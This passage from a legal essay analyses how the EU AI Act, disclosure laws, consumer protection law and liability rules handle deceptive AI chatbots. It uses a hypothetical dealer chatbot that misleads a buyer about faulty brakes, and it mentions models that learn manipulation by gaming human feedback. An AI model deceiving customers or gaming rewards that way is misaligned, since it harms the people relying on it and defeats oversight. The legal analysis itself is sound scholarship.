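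The words "objective or effect" mean that nobody has to prove that the dealer or the developer set out to distort Ivan's choice. The Act's preamble adds that they need not have intended the harm. But the first condition contains the word "purposefully", so a purely accidental error should fall outside the ban. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices interpret the word broadly, acknowledging that a system may pick up manipulative techniques from its training data, or by gaming human feedback, without its provider wanting this. On that reading, a regulator could ask what the technique is for instead of what anyone intended, which is close to the test for functional intention. Courts have not yet said how much evidence of purpose they would require in a case about a model that learned by trial and error to mislead.

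The harm threshold excludes more cases than the question of intent does. The preamble mentions important effects on physical or psychological health or on financial interests. Failing brakes could kill Ivan, so the BMW case would probably meet the threshold. If the chatbot deceived him into paying €300 too much for a safe car, that case probably would not, even if the chatbot did the same to 10,000 other buyers. The preamble also covers harm that builds up over time, which could help someone misled by a companion chatbot for months. Under the preamble, common and lawful advertising practices are not in themselves harmful manipulation. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

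Disclosure laws follow what Park and colleagues call the "bot-or-not" approach. The EU's AI Act requires providers to build systems so that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. California's 2018 bot law is narrower. It forbids using a bot to mislead someone about its artificial identity, but only if the purpose is to deceive them about the content of the conversation in order to sell something or influence a vote. Prosecutors have to prove that purpose, a difficulty the EU's wording mostly avoids.

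California's companion chatbot law applies to systems that meet people's social needs over many conversations. An operator must tell users that the companion is artificial if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that they are not talking to a person and suggest a break. Operators also need a procedure for conversations about suicide. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. An early draft would also have required operators to prevent reward tactics that encourage excessive use, but legislators removed that requirement.

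Disclosure corrects only the false belief about what the speaker is. It would have spoiled the simulated romance scam, whose participants thought they were writing to a person. But Ivan may know he is talking to a chatbot and still believe what it says about the brakes. He would learn more from a notice that the chatbot works for the dealer and is rewarded for sales, but none of these disclosure rules requires such a notice.

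Consumer protection law is the oldest of these rules, but it handles the car sale best. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a trader's statement is misleading if its overall presentation is likely to deceive the average consumer into a purchase they would not otherwise make, even if every fact in it is correct. That covers the true remark about the March inspection. The US Federal Trade Commission likewise asks whether a statement or omission is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to the purchase, and it does not have to show that the seller meant to deceive.

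But these laws were easier to enforce when a trader published one advertisement that any competitor or journalist could check. Ivan might complain after an accident, but he could not show that the chatbot had treated him differently from a mechanic unless an investigator obtained the other conversations. The standard of the average consumer is also hard to apply to a message that targets one person's unusual mistake, though the directive judges practices aimed at an identifiable vulnerable group by that group's standard. The directive covers only traders, so it would not apply if Donald were selling his own car.

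### Who has to answer for the machine?

Courts and legislators have mostly refused to let a business blame its software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a man whose grandmother had died that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. Air Canada argued in effect that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A British Columbia tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay him about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. Nothing suggests that the chatbot had a motive to deceive, but the tribunal's reasoning would apply at least as well to one that did. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from using the defence that the system caused the harm autonomously.

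So the dealer is responsible to Ivan for what his chatbot says, whether he told it to lie or only rewarded it for sales. This partly addresses the worry that nobody is responsible when a machine works out a deception by itself. Dividing the blame between the dealer and the company that trained the model is harder. The AI Act's ban applies to both supplying and using a deceptive system, but the developer could argue that its model was honest until the dealer gave it a sales target, and the dealer could argue that he had no way to see what the model had learned.

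The EU's revised Product Liability Directive may give Ivan a claim against the developer. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault, but it covers only products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. If the chatbot's lie counted as a defect and Ivan was injured when the brakes failed, he could seek compensation. If he noticed the faulty brakes in time and had only paid too much for the car, he would have no claim under the directive, because it does not cover purely financial loss.
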